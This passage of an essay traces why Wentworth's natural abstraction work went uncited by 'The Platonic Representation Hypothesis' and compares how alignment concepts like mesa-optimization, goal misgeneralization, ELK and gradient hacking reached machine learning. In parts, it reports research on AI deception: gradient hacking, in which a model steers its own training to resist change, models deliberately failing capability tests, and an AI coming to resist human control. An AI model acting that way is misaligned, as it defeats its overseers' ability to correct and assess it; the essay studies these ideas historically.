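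Wentworth replied that he added formality only when he knew it was the right kind. He expected the eventual theorems to need finite approximations and did not yet know how to handle them, so his proof sketches included only the detail he thought would survive. He also argued that academic incentives push people to make their work defensible, often by adding unrealistic assumptions that allow a complete proof. He wanted to find the truth quickly and thought defensible proofs could wait until he had all the pieces of the theory.

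One of the reviewers agreed with part of this and admitted adding things to past papers only to make the papers defensible. But the reviewer thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster, and warned against the opposite failure of thinking about important problems for years without producing a concrete result anyone can use. The reviewer also guessed that Wentworth's style of argument and definition would work well for very few people in the long run.

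The other critical review from 2023 supports that guess. Its author wanted the project to succeed and had thought about similar ideas independently. He questioned Wentworth persistently on a trip together that delays stretched to about 36 hours, and they also corresponded online, but he still did not fully understand the technical claims. A machine-learning researcher with only a few hours for related work would have had little chance of understanding them.

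Wentworth wrote in one post that he would mostly ignore some mathematical subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later." Jenner and colleagues replied in their review that this division of labour can work well, but only if someone does the cleanup. Two of his theorems had been public for about a year and a half before the reviewers wrote the first full proofs.

Their review is also the best test of this explanation, because from March 2023 it gave the main claims, proofs of two theorems and a survey of academic work in a single post. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" came out 14 months later and doesn't cite the review either. Scattered, informal posts may well have kept people from noticing the hypothesis in its first three years, but by 2024 they were no longer an obstacle for anyone who knew of the review.

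### Little engagement in the other direction

The reviewers' third complaint about method was that Wentworth engaged too little with existing work, and this complaint affects citations most directly. They argued that he was missing ideas and evidence from people who had worked on similar concepts, and that researchers from those fields would follow his work more easily if he explained which parts were new and which restated familiar ideas. Wentworth answered the review almost point by point, including the complaints about precision and experiments, but did not address this one.

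A later commenter added that the agenda needed to engage with learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. If every capable mind is supposed to learn the same abstractions, it matters which abstractions a mind can learn. Learning theory would also have been a natural place for machine-learning theorists to join in.

Krueger's *Publish or perish*, a forum post, urges alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics. Commenters under it describe the same problem more broadly. One outsider complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work" on LessWrong. A researcher who writes for both forums and journals said that submitting some forum work for review would quickly reveal that it duplicates published work. These are opinions, but they fit what happened with common information and natural latents.

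### Closer precursors

Huh and colleagues give four examples of arguments related to their own, drawn from representation learning and neighbouring fields. One is a 2024 conference paper by Richens and Everitt, who prove that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. This result is very similar to what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a proof that any system under a certain pressure will develop a certain property. Jenner and colleagues describe how a selection theorem could support natural abstractions, but in 2023 they knew of none that did. Huh and colleagues therefore had a conference paper to cite even for the part of the argument closest to Wentworth's wider programme.

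This also explains why some academic papers are not cited. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching experiments appeared in the same year as Li and colleagues' paper and could serve as the early evidence that separate networks learn compatible representations. Citing *Rosetta Neurons* for the work on individual neurons could make citing *Zoom In* unnecessary.

This explanation is hard to refute because almost any omitted work has some substitute. A step in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" for which Wentworth was the only earlier source would refute it, but no such step is apparent.

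Huh and colleagues also credited a group that had compared vision and language encoders at about the same time. Authors who wanted to exaggerate their originality would have had more reason to omit that paper than Wentworth's posts about gears and gases. Including it makes it somewhat more likely that they didn't know about Wentworth's work or didn't think it was related.

### Standing in the field

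Wentworth had no university or company affiliation, and the host of AXRP introduced him in a 2022 interview as an independent researcher. An author might worry that reviewers would take a paper less seriously if it cited an independent researcher's posts on a forum known for speculation about dangerous AI. One commenter on *Publish or perish* assumed that people who publish only on LessWrong get fewer citations and less recognition, and thought that others could more easily steal their ideas.

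Some evidence suggests that academics don't avoid alignment sources altogether. The platonic paper cites the survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, which in turn cites "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems", a research agenda for AI alignment. But that agenda is a paper, so the citation doesn't show how the same authors would have treated a forum post. The platonic paper also cites informal web sources, but these come from OpenAI and Meta, which have high standing in machine learning, so they don't show how a forum post would be treated either.

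The ICML reviewers could have pointed out the omission. Huh and colleagues thank them for suggesting "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an idea that is hard to convey in an image, so at least one reviewer was thinking about where the paper's hypothesis might fail. Perhaps none of them had heard of natural abstractions, or perhaps one mentioned the idea and the authors saw no need to add it. The reference list would be the same whether the authors had never heard of the work or deliberately avoided citing it. Without a draft, a review or a recollection from someone involved, there is no direct evidence that the idea's low standing explains the omission, though it remains a possible explanation.

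### Why the work stayed on the forums

Machine-learning researchers had no paper to cite partly because many people in alignment had decided that papers were not worth the effort. *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a forum list from about 2011 about the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), says that journal articles take a lot of time and money, that journals dislike novelty, and that Yudkowsky and Bostrom's work outside journals seemed to have had more influence than their journal articles. It also suggests that collaborating with established academics would be easier than becoming established oneself.

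More than a decade later, people were still having the same argument under *Publish or perish*. One alignment researcher estimated that, for some projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would cut the research done by half or more, but expected good ideas to reach academia anyway through alignment researchers in computer science departments. Someone else replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people who can build on the work, and that the researcher hadn't counted this.

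Commenters also disagreed about how hard it is to get a forum post onto arXiv. One said that arXiv's moderators had made clear they did not want such posts. Someone who had written a post recommending arXiv thought this was greatly overstated, since submitting something that already looks like a paper can take less than an hour. Another commenter reported getting two forum projects onto arXiv, but only after significantly rewriting and expanding both.

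Ideas can also reach academics through informal contact. One participant, who works partly on neuroscience, said that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas this way than would have through journal articles. Another replied that the first was unusually proactive and that most people would do better with papers. Wentworth's own attempt at personal contact, a 2021 talk at the Topos Institute summit, was addressed to category theorists rather than people who train networks.

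Interest may have fallen on the forums as well. One of the 2023 review's authors later had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less. The suggested reasons were that Wentworth was writing less about them, that other directions in AI safety had attracted attention, and that he no longer mentored in a programme that had introduced many junior researchers to his ideas. Some people may also have quietly become more pessimistic.

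### Was a citation owed?

Scientists generally have to credit work they used and earlier publications of the same result. On the available evidence, Huh and colleagues did not use Wentworth's posts, and the posts did not report the same result. They took their central derivation from Isola's earlier research and their measure from computer vision. Nobody had used the natural abstraction hypothesis to predict that better language models would have neighbourhoods more like those of vision models. Huh and colleagues also do not present the general idea as theirs. They write that it "is not unique to Plato" and point to philosophers and other machine-learning researchers.

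The case for a citation is that "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" appeared at ICML as a position paper. Part of its contribution is a point of view, so earlier statements of that view are more relevant than they would be to a paper that only reported measurements. Wentworth's claim that many kinds of mind learn the same concepts because of how the world is structured is closer to the paper's hypothesis than a principle about domesticated animals is. A one-sentence mention would also have led readers to the 2023 review, which warns that two systems can hold the same information in forms that nobody could translate. This would have improved the paper, but leaving out a useful source is much less serious than failing to credit a source the paper drew on.

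A citation standard strict enough to fault Huh and colleagues would also fault Wentworth and Lorell. They write that their conditions "offer any mathematical foothold at all" on the problem of shared concepts, yet they cite nothing on identifiability or common information. The 1970s work on common information is a closer precedent for natural latents than Wentworth's posts were for Huh and colleagues' paper. In both cases, the authors most likely did not know the other literature well enough to see the connection.

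Theorists writing now have earlier published results to cite. The 2025 theorems address nearly the same question as Cifuentes's work, so the case for his citing them is much stronger than the case for citing Wentworth's posts was in 2024.

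## What carried other alignment concepts into machine learning

Other ideas from alignment research have reached machine-learning papers, so starting outside academia doesn't always keep an idea there. Four of them make a useful comparison with natural abstractions:

- *Mesa-optimization* happens when training produces a model that itself runs an optimization algorithm.
- *Goal misgeneralization* happens when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.
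- *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves.
- *Gradient hacking* is what a deceptive model would be doing if it behaved in ways that steer how training changes it.

Researchers who did not coin the first three concepts now use them in experiments. Gradient hacking comes from the same paper as mesa-optimization, but it is still mostly debated rather than tested.

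### Mesa-optimization

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimizer" to replace "optimization daemon", which they thought made the models sound too human. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

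They worry mainly that a learned optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may learn to look for red things, and then walk past a blue door to reach a red object that isn't a door.

The earliest known outside experiment came four years later, from researchers at Google and ETH Zürich. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They wanted to know how such networks learn from an input sequence while their weights stay fixed.

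Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and the prediction rule is "multiply the current number by Φ". The squared error over the two known steps is:

½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)²

At Φ = 0 the slope of this error is −10, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 moves Φ to 2, and the rule predicts 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out such a step as it processes a sequence. Trained single-layer networks did so almost exactly, and a version of gradient descent with several steps closely matched the errors of deeper networks.

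The paper credits Hubinger and colleagues for the term "mesa-optimization" and keeps the idea that training can produce an optimizer nobody designed. But the learned objective and the training objective are both the error in predicting the next item, so the experiment can't show a conflict between them. It is also debatable whether a single gradient step counts as a search.

Both meanings are still in use. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cite von Oswald and colleagues. Two theoretical papers on learning from context, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) and *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026), cite Hubinger and colleagues directly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches the original sense, including the danger of a mismatch.

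### Goal misgeneralization

The red-door example already contains this idea, and Hubinger later called it an "objective robustness failure" in a forum post. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They first used Hubinger's term, then switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed.

In CoinRun, a video game, an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

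The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply moving right. To check, the experimenters made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it.

Several features made this work easy for academics to use. The games were modified versions of Procgen, an existing benchmark for generalization, and the code was public. The ideas for two of the other test environments came from forum posts. AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, had brought the original authors together. David Krueger, an academic at Cambridge, joined after the first preprint. He proposed the formal definition and did much of the writing before the paper appeared at ICML 2022.

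The definition shifted from internal structure to behaviour. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be settled by its behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues ask only whether an agent behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward, so researchers can see the CoinRun agent miss the coin without decoding its network. They chose a term that doesn't depend on any notion of optimization, and state that they don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

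Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, broadened the definition beyond reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. They gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked, "What's 6?" A new team had adopted the concept, but it was connected to both earlier groups through Shah, who had advised them.

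*CoinRun* (2023) reused the game to test a different training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training can produce the failure when it approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case shortfall from the best possible reward. The behavioural definition was enough for both papers.

Other researchers brought inner goals back into the concept of goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses it to introduce "internally-represented goals". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and *Institutional AI* (2026) use CoinRun in arguments about far more capable systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the concept to explain how an AI system given a benign goal might come to resist human control.

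### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) as a Google document in December 2021 (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, the predicted video may look fine even though the model has the information that something is wrong. The problem is to train the model to report that information.

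A model trained on human judgements might learn to give the answer a person would infer from the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses ARC's framing, which contrasts this "human simulator" with a "direct translator" that reports what the model itself represents. ARC's announcement describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is very close to the question about Alice and Bob that natural latents are meant to address.

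Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned part of this into a machine-learning task. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and recorded a model's activations for each question with the answer "yes" and again with "no". They then trained a small probe to turn the activations into two probabilities of truth, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing:

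[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Training does not use the correct answers.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Putting wrong answers in the prompt reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't reduce the probe's accuracy on that model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later pointed out that the method assumes truth is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, which may not be the case.

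Burns and colleagues kept the idea that a model may hold information its output doesn't convey. They used questions with known answers so that they could score the probe. This left out ARC's hardest case, in which nobody can check the answer, and most of the problem of translating between two models of the world.

Later experiments moved further from that case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. In a second 2025 paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, they called the task "secret elicitation". The most effective method in that paper was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let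 the model continue, which requires no access to its internals.

Credit for ELK also shifted. *Split Personality Training* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues, who wrote ARC's report, but *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) calls ELK a "field" and cites Burns and colleagues. *MechELK* (2026) states that Mallen and colleagues, who built the quirky models, formally introduced the problem. Counting citations of ARC's report would therefore understate its influence.

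*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) returns to the original problem and defines "latent" as unobserved by the people asking the questions. Wentworth and Lorell use the word for a latent variable in the model's own explanation of its data. A fact can be latent in the first sense without being latent in the second.

### Gradient hacking

This idea first appeared in a footnote to the 2019 paper, and Hubinger expanded it later that year in the post *Gradient hacking*. In his example, a model checks whether its goal has changed and performs terribly if it has. Any small change to the goal would then increase the error, so gradient descent would not change it.

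One commenter objected that the check must tolerate some change in the goal. Training could keep pushing the goal towards the limit and, because training moves in finite steps, would eventually push it past. Hubinger had written that if the check were actually making the model fail, gradient descent would probably remove the check.

Attempts to build an example of gradient hacking have been unsuccessful. Another commenter trained a network to misread handwritten 3s as 8s and tried to eliminate the gradients that would correct the error. Further training fixed it anyway, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) also reports a failed attempt to construct one by hand, but allows that the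 failure might reflect a lack of creativity.

The concept did appear in longer works on AI risk. *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests starting with an artificially easy version of the task. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls the required capabilities "understudied" and proposes two tests, one of which checks whether a model can control its own output probabilities when instructed. It says neither test is suitable yet, because a model could fail them deliberately.

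| Concept | First statement | First citable paper | Earliest known experiment | Early outside use | Use in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimization | By 2016, under other names | June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues | September 2023, von Oswald and colleagues | The same experiment | Theory of learning from context; AI safety |
| Goal misgeneralization | June 2019, without the name | May 2021, Langosco and colleagues | The same paper | October 2022, Shah and colleagues | Training methods; AI safety |
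| ELK | December 2021, Christiano and colleagues | December 2022, Burns and colleagues | The same paper | The same paper | Probing, hidden secrets, theory |
| Gradient hacking | June 2019, in a footnote | The same paper | Informal attempts, unsuccessful | By January 2023, Conjecture | Forum discussion |
| Natural abstractions | By early 2020, Wentworth's posts | 2024, Wentworth and Lorell | Summer 2022, Wentworth's informal checks | March 2023, Jenner and colleagues' forum review | Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems |

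### What the widely used concepts share

A citable paper is not enough to carry a concept into machine learning. Mesa-optimization and gradient hacking appeared in the same paper, but only mesa-optimization became a regular subject of experiments. The comparison isn't perfect, because mesa-optimization was the paper's main topic and gradient hacking was in a less visible footnote. ELK shows that the people who coin a concept don't need to write a conventional paper themselves, as long as somebody else does.

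Goal misgeneralization went from forum posts to ICML through a mixed team, helped by authors who belong to both the alignment and machine-learning communities. Lawrence Chan also belongs to both, but the 2023 review of natural abstractions he co-wrote stayed on the forums. Von Oswald and colleagues' use of mesa-optimization suggests that a paper can sometimes bring a concept into machine learning without a shared author.

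Published experiments best explain which concepts spread. Mesa-optimization, ELK and goal misgeneralization are widely used and have all been tested in published experiments, whereas gradient hacking and natural abstractions have had only informal checks. But outsiders ran the first known experiments on mesa-optimization and ELK, so those experiments were part of the uptake and can't explain how it began. Goal misgeneralization is the only one of the three that was clearly demonstrated before it spread.

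In all three cases, the idea fit experiments that researchers were already running. They were studying how transformers learn from context, training probes on activations, and testing agents on altered games. Gradient hacking had no comparable line of experiments to join, because nobody knew how to build a gradient hacker to study. Natural abstractions fit existing work on comparing representations, but Wentworth's theory offered no practical measure to use in that work.

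When the other three concepts were adapted to machine learning, each lost whatever experimenters couldn't score, such as the conflict between objectives, the goal inside the network or the question nobody can answer. The natural abstraction hypothesis would probably have lost its claims about information at a distance and about all capable minds. That would have left the claim that separately trained networks learn similar things, which interpretability researchers already called universality. The simplified hypothesis would therefore mostly have duplicated an existing name, whereas the other three concepts gave experimenters convenient new ones.

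### Boundary objects

Sociologists use the term *boundary object* for something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. It is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in Berkeley whose director, patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers all had different concerns. A trapper and a zoologist can both handle the same specimen without sharing a theory of evolution. The term has spread widely, and by 2010 Star was worried about how others were using it.

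Researchers can treat CoinRun as a test of generalization or as a warning about misaligned AI. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how its methods reduce goal misgeneralization but states that the work wasn't based on that perspective.

Academic machine learning researchers can already use the neighbour score as a common measure, even when they disagree about what it shows. Huh and colleagues treat a rising score as a sign of convergence on reality, while Koepke and colleagues treat the same score as agreement on broad categories. It would be less useful to natural abstraction researchers, because two models can share an exact natural latent and still score close to chance.

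A natural latent could connect more groups in principle. An information theorist can read it as the case in which two definitions of common information coincide, an interpretability researcher as a test for a feature, and an alignment researcher as a guarantee of translation. All three would be using the same two conditions, but they lack a shared object to work on, comparable to CoinRun. One candidate is a set of small networks trained on rolls of dice with unknown biases, along with public code that measures how nearly each network's activations meet the two conditions. Measuring this in a large language model would be much harder, because it requires estimating how much information long lists of numbers share.

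### How much five cases can show

This section includes these five concepts because people still talk about them. It leaves out ideas that disappeared despite having a paper, a demonstration and well-connected authors, and those ideas would be the best evidence against all of these factors.

With so few cases, a factor can also match the pattern of uptake by luck. Suppose a factor has nothing to do with uptake but applies to three of the five concepts. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the three that spread. With four independent factors of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The cases aren't independent either, since mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization and gradient hacking all go back to the 2019 paper.

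It may also be too early to count natural latents among the failures. The earliest known outside experiment on mesa-optimization came 51 months after the first paper on it. The same interval after the September 2025 theorems would end in December 2029.

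## Would the same results have come anyway?

How widely an idea is used is a poor guide to how much it contributed. Even a concept that appears in thousands of papers may have changed very little, because someone else may have been about to propose it. It might also have taken decades for anyone else to find a theorem that nobody cites. To judge the natural abstraction work, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which we can't observe. The best evidence about that comes from people who reached similar ideas on their own.

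### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples". The second discovery may come years after the first, as long as the second discoverer doesn't know about the first. By 1922, two other sociologists had listed about 150 examples. In a 1961 paper that *Classics in Historiography of Science* discusses, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

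Merton thought that discoverers were replaceable only under conditions that nobody had identified well. When two people independently solve a problem, we know it would have been solved even if one of them hadn't worked on it. But we usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so we can't tell how easily the solution might have been missed. If fewer people had been working on the problem, it might have stayed unsolved for a long time.

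Removing one researcher delays a result more when fewer others are working on it. Suppose each researcher has a 10% chance of solving a problem in any given year. Ten researchers would take about 1.5 years on average, and removing one would delay the solution by about five weeks. Two researchers would take 5.3 years on average, and removing one would delay it by almost five years. If there were only one researcher, removing that person would leave nobody to solve it.

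Merton also argued that the additional discoverers are not superfluous, because a discovery doesn't always become part of science as soon as someone makes it. Scientists often overlook a published finding until somebody else makes it again, and they are more likely to notice one that several people have made. The theory of multiples was itself an example. Merton complained that people had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half without developing it any further.

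The natural abstraction work might have contributed the claim that representations converge, the condition under which translation between agents is guaranteed, or the treatment of convergence as an AI alignment question. Some of these were much more likely than others to have appeared without it.

### The claim that representations converge

This part would almost certainly have come anyway. Academic researchers were testing the idea about five years before Wentworth began writing about abstraction. Huh and colleagues built their broader version, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", on work from their own field and neighbouring ones, and other groups were comparing vision and language models at about the same time. The paper would probably have been the same if Wentworth had never written about abstraction.

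His own claim is wider, because it covers people and many other kinds of mind. Machine-learning researchers have neither replaced nor confirmed that part. A bold claim can still be a contribution if it prompts someone to run the decisive experiment, but nobody has run it yet.

### The condition for guaranteed translation

The 2025 theorems by Wentworth and Lorell are the results least likely to have been found anyway. Gács, Körner and Wyner did not pose their problems in terms of two agents with different explanations of the same data, and Roeder and colleagues covered only models of a particular form.

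Someone who asked the question would not have found it very hard to answer. The exact proof takes a few lines. One former scientist, commenting on an earlier post about natural latents, found it "blindingly obvious" that they exist and are nearly unique, since scientists rely on this all the time, but was still glad to have a proof. However, few people were asking. Only a handful of researchers work on the agenda, so this looks more like the case where only one or two people are working on a problem.

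A few others were approaching the same question, however. One alignment researcher, commenting on the review by Jenner and colleagues, described a conjecture that two agents in the same universe with similar information should eventually reach similar beliefs. The researcher pointed out that such agreement about the world leaves open whether the agents' beliefs have the same internal structure, which natural abstractions seem to require. Cifuentes's 2026 theorems do address internal structure. Someone would probably have proved a comparable result within several years, though perhaps for a narrower class of models.

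How much a delay of several years would have mattered depends on what the theorems can do. In a comment on the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, one reader suggested an attractive application. If the theorems still held when two agents' predictions agreed only approximately, there would have to be an approximate mapping between human concepts and some of a superintelligent system's concepts in any area where the system predicts only slightly better than people do. One of the authors agreed, but said that the theorems don't always hold when agreement is only approximate, and that a different version based on Solomonoff induction (a theory of prediction that favours short computer programs) does.

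Another reader described a possible use of the result. If an AI system's latent makes the observations independent, and each observation is enough to recover the quantity people care about, then people could in principle work out that quantity from the latent without making the observations themselves. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine.

Neither application exists yet. The author who replied thought that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused" about language and agency as well as natural abstractions. The authors plan to work out the core of a theory of agency before putting it into practice. So far, little outside the alignment forums would be different without the theorems.

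### Convergence as an alignment question

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 post announcing his project, connects convergence to the things people care about. A researcher comparing two vision models has no particular reason to consider that connection.

A December 2021 post listed on the topic page *Natural Abstraction* argues that the hypothesis, if true, could make deception more likely. If the training objective is a natural abstraction, a system can easily model it, and a system that models its training objective well can better pretend to pursue it. A commenter thought the opposite, because a system that easily learns the intended objective may simply adopt it.

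Before Wentworth's project post, alignment researchers had already discussed the claim, associated with Chris Olah and Rohin Shah, that AI systems learn increasingly human-like abstractions, at least up to a point. In its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC also asked how to translate between a machine's model of the world and a human's. The alignment question would therefore have come up without Wentworth, but people probably wouldn't have had a named hypothesis that they could divide into separate claims and dispute.

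His work probably made the most difference here, because it affected how some alignment researchers spent their time. For example, one of the three reviewers worked on the 2023 review as part of a mentoring programme. More than 50 forum posts and comments link to the review, although some are copies of the same post on two sites.

Links and hours measure attention that could have gone to other work. One of the reviewers later recalled that many junior researchers had been excited about natural abstractions, and that some of them had too rosy a picture of the progress being made. Those researchers would otherwise have worked on something else, quite possibly other alignment research. The contribution is the difference between what they learned and what they would have learned on those other projects, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

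Jenner and colleagues saw four ways the agenda could help with alignment. It could show which other research directions were promising, define concepts such as "values", help researchers judge whether a definition was good, and improve interpretability. The third is the most ambitious, because a successful theory might let researchers evaluate definitions somewhat as proofs let them evaluate mathematical claims. The reviewers thought this unlikely but possibly worth pursuing, because the benefit would be so large.

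The reviewers were more cautious about whether other work needed a theory of abstraction first. Random variables are functions on a sample space, and a rigorous account of sample spaces requires measure theory, yet people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Similarly, a theory of abstraction might make the concept of "values" more precise without being needed for most research on values. The reviewers didn't think the analogy was close enough to refute the case for the agenda, but it weakens the claim that alignment would be stuck without it.

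### How much is a lead worth?

Wentworth announced his project in April 2021, about three years before the platonic paper came out in May 2024. It is natural to assume that a lead of three years must have sped things up. But a lead helps later researchers only if they hear about the idea in time and use it. Let L be the lead and p the probability that the idea reaches them and affects their work. Then:

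expected time saved ≤ p × L

The right-hand side is a maximum, because even researchers who use the idea may not save the whole of the lead. Here is the calculation for two values of p, which are illustrative assumptions and not estimates:

| Chance of transmission, p | Lead, L | Most time saved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 years | 0.15 years, or about 8 weeks |
| 50% | 3 years | 1.5 years |

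If p is 5%, starting another three years earlier adds only about eight weeks, the same as raising p to 10%. Someone whose work rarely leaves a small community may do more by spending an afternoon explaining it to the right outsider than by being years ahead.

Even the table's figures are generous. None of the three families of language models in the platonic paper's main experiment existed in April 2021, so the experiment could not have happened three years earlier, whatever its authors had read.

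How likely an idea is to spread also depends on who has it. Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that the way scientists allocate rewards affects how ideas and findings spread among them. The same post might have had a better chance of reaching Isola's laboratory if a famous professor had written it.

Wentworth's work most likely did not speed up "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", since nothing in the available record suggests that the paper drew on it. But the natural-latent theorems gained their lead over machine-learning research only in 2025, and theorists in that field could still use them.

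### Influence that leaves no citation

A missing citation doesn't prove that an idea had no influence. Wentworth explained his ideas on AXRP and at the Topos summit, and people repeat what they hear without noting where they heard it. A LessWrong reader could have mentioned one of his ideas to a colleague, who then brought it up at a lab meeting without knowing where it came from.

Even people who study scientific credit can misjudge how much of it others deserve. Merton's 1968 paper relied on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. He knew this all along, but it took him five years to see how much credit she deserved. In 1973 he wrote that he had drawn on her material so heavily that they should have been joint authors, and he repeated this in a later article.

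The communities certainly had some contact in this case. A reader of the December 2021 post on the hypothesis's implications pointed out that interpretability researchers discussed closely related ideas as "universality" and "convergent learning", and linked to examples. More recently, a reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the forum post that proposes a rival to Wentworth's hypothesis, suggested that its author explain how the proposal relates to the platonic hypothesis. Both readers brought outside work to the forum, and the first comment is evidence that ideas moved there from interpretability research.

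If Wentworth's work had influenced the platonic paper, one might expect traces of his more unusual ideas. The paper's mathematical argument uses neither information that survives over long distances nor quantities that can be recovered from many parts of a system, and its central idea was already in Isola's earlier research. A vague influence, such as making the general idea seem more plausible, would leave no such trace. Only a recollection or a message from someone involved could reveal it, so it remains possible, but there is no evidence for it.

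Citations can also disappear through what Merton called obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so widely accepted in a field that people stop crediting its source. This can't explain the missing citations here, because there is no sign that machine-learning researchers ever took the natural abstraction hypothesis for granted.

### What rediscovery says in the work's favour

People who think the work had little counterfactual value must still accept that later research partly vindicated it. Merton thought independent discoveries help confirm a finding, although scientists have also made the same mistake independently. Wentworth argued from gases, gears and how children learn words, whereas Huh and colleagues compared trained networks. Because they used such different evidence, their agreement supports the hypothesis more strongly than agreement between two laboratories testing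 the same models would.

The hypothesis was also not obvious to everyone in 2021. A commenter on Wentworth's project post thought the strong form was "pretty much false", because different languages, cultures and even academic fields come up with different abstractions, even though all people have nearly the same kind of brain. The similarity later found between vision and language models makes some form of convergence more plausible than this argument suggests, but it doesn't resolve the objection about people.

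Being right early is a reason to take someone's untested claims more seriously, and people who believed the hypothesis in 2021 could have used it when choosing what to work on. Both benefits went mainly to readers of the alignment forums.

Another defence comes from Merton, who argued that others would eventually make a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would take many scientists to make them all. Whether or not Wentworth is a genius in this sense, replacing his work would have taken several groups. Huh and colleagues supplied the claim about networks, ARC supplied a problem about translating between models, and information theorists had most of the mathematics. Wentworth combined these subjects in one research programme, and it isn't clear that anyone else would have.

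The main reason not to rate the theorems too highly is that natural latents overlap so much with the 1970s work on common information. Wentworth and Lorell mostly added the interpretation in terms of two agents, the guarantee of translation and the error bounds. If the 2025 theorems count as original because nobody had applied the mathematics to this question, then Huh and colleagues' measurement of convergence across modalities is original by the same standard.

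The formula for lead time also applies to the information theorists. Gács and Körner published their work on common information in 1973, and the topic page dates the post "Natural Latents: The Math" to December 2023. Wentworth and Lorell's references suggest that they had not come across common information. If so, the 50-year lead saved them no time. Their rediscovery did help the older work reach new readers, since the two LessWrong posts that explain common information do so to analyse natural latents.
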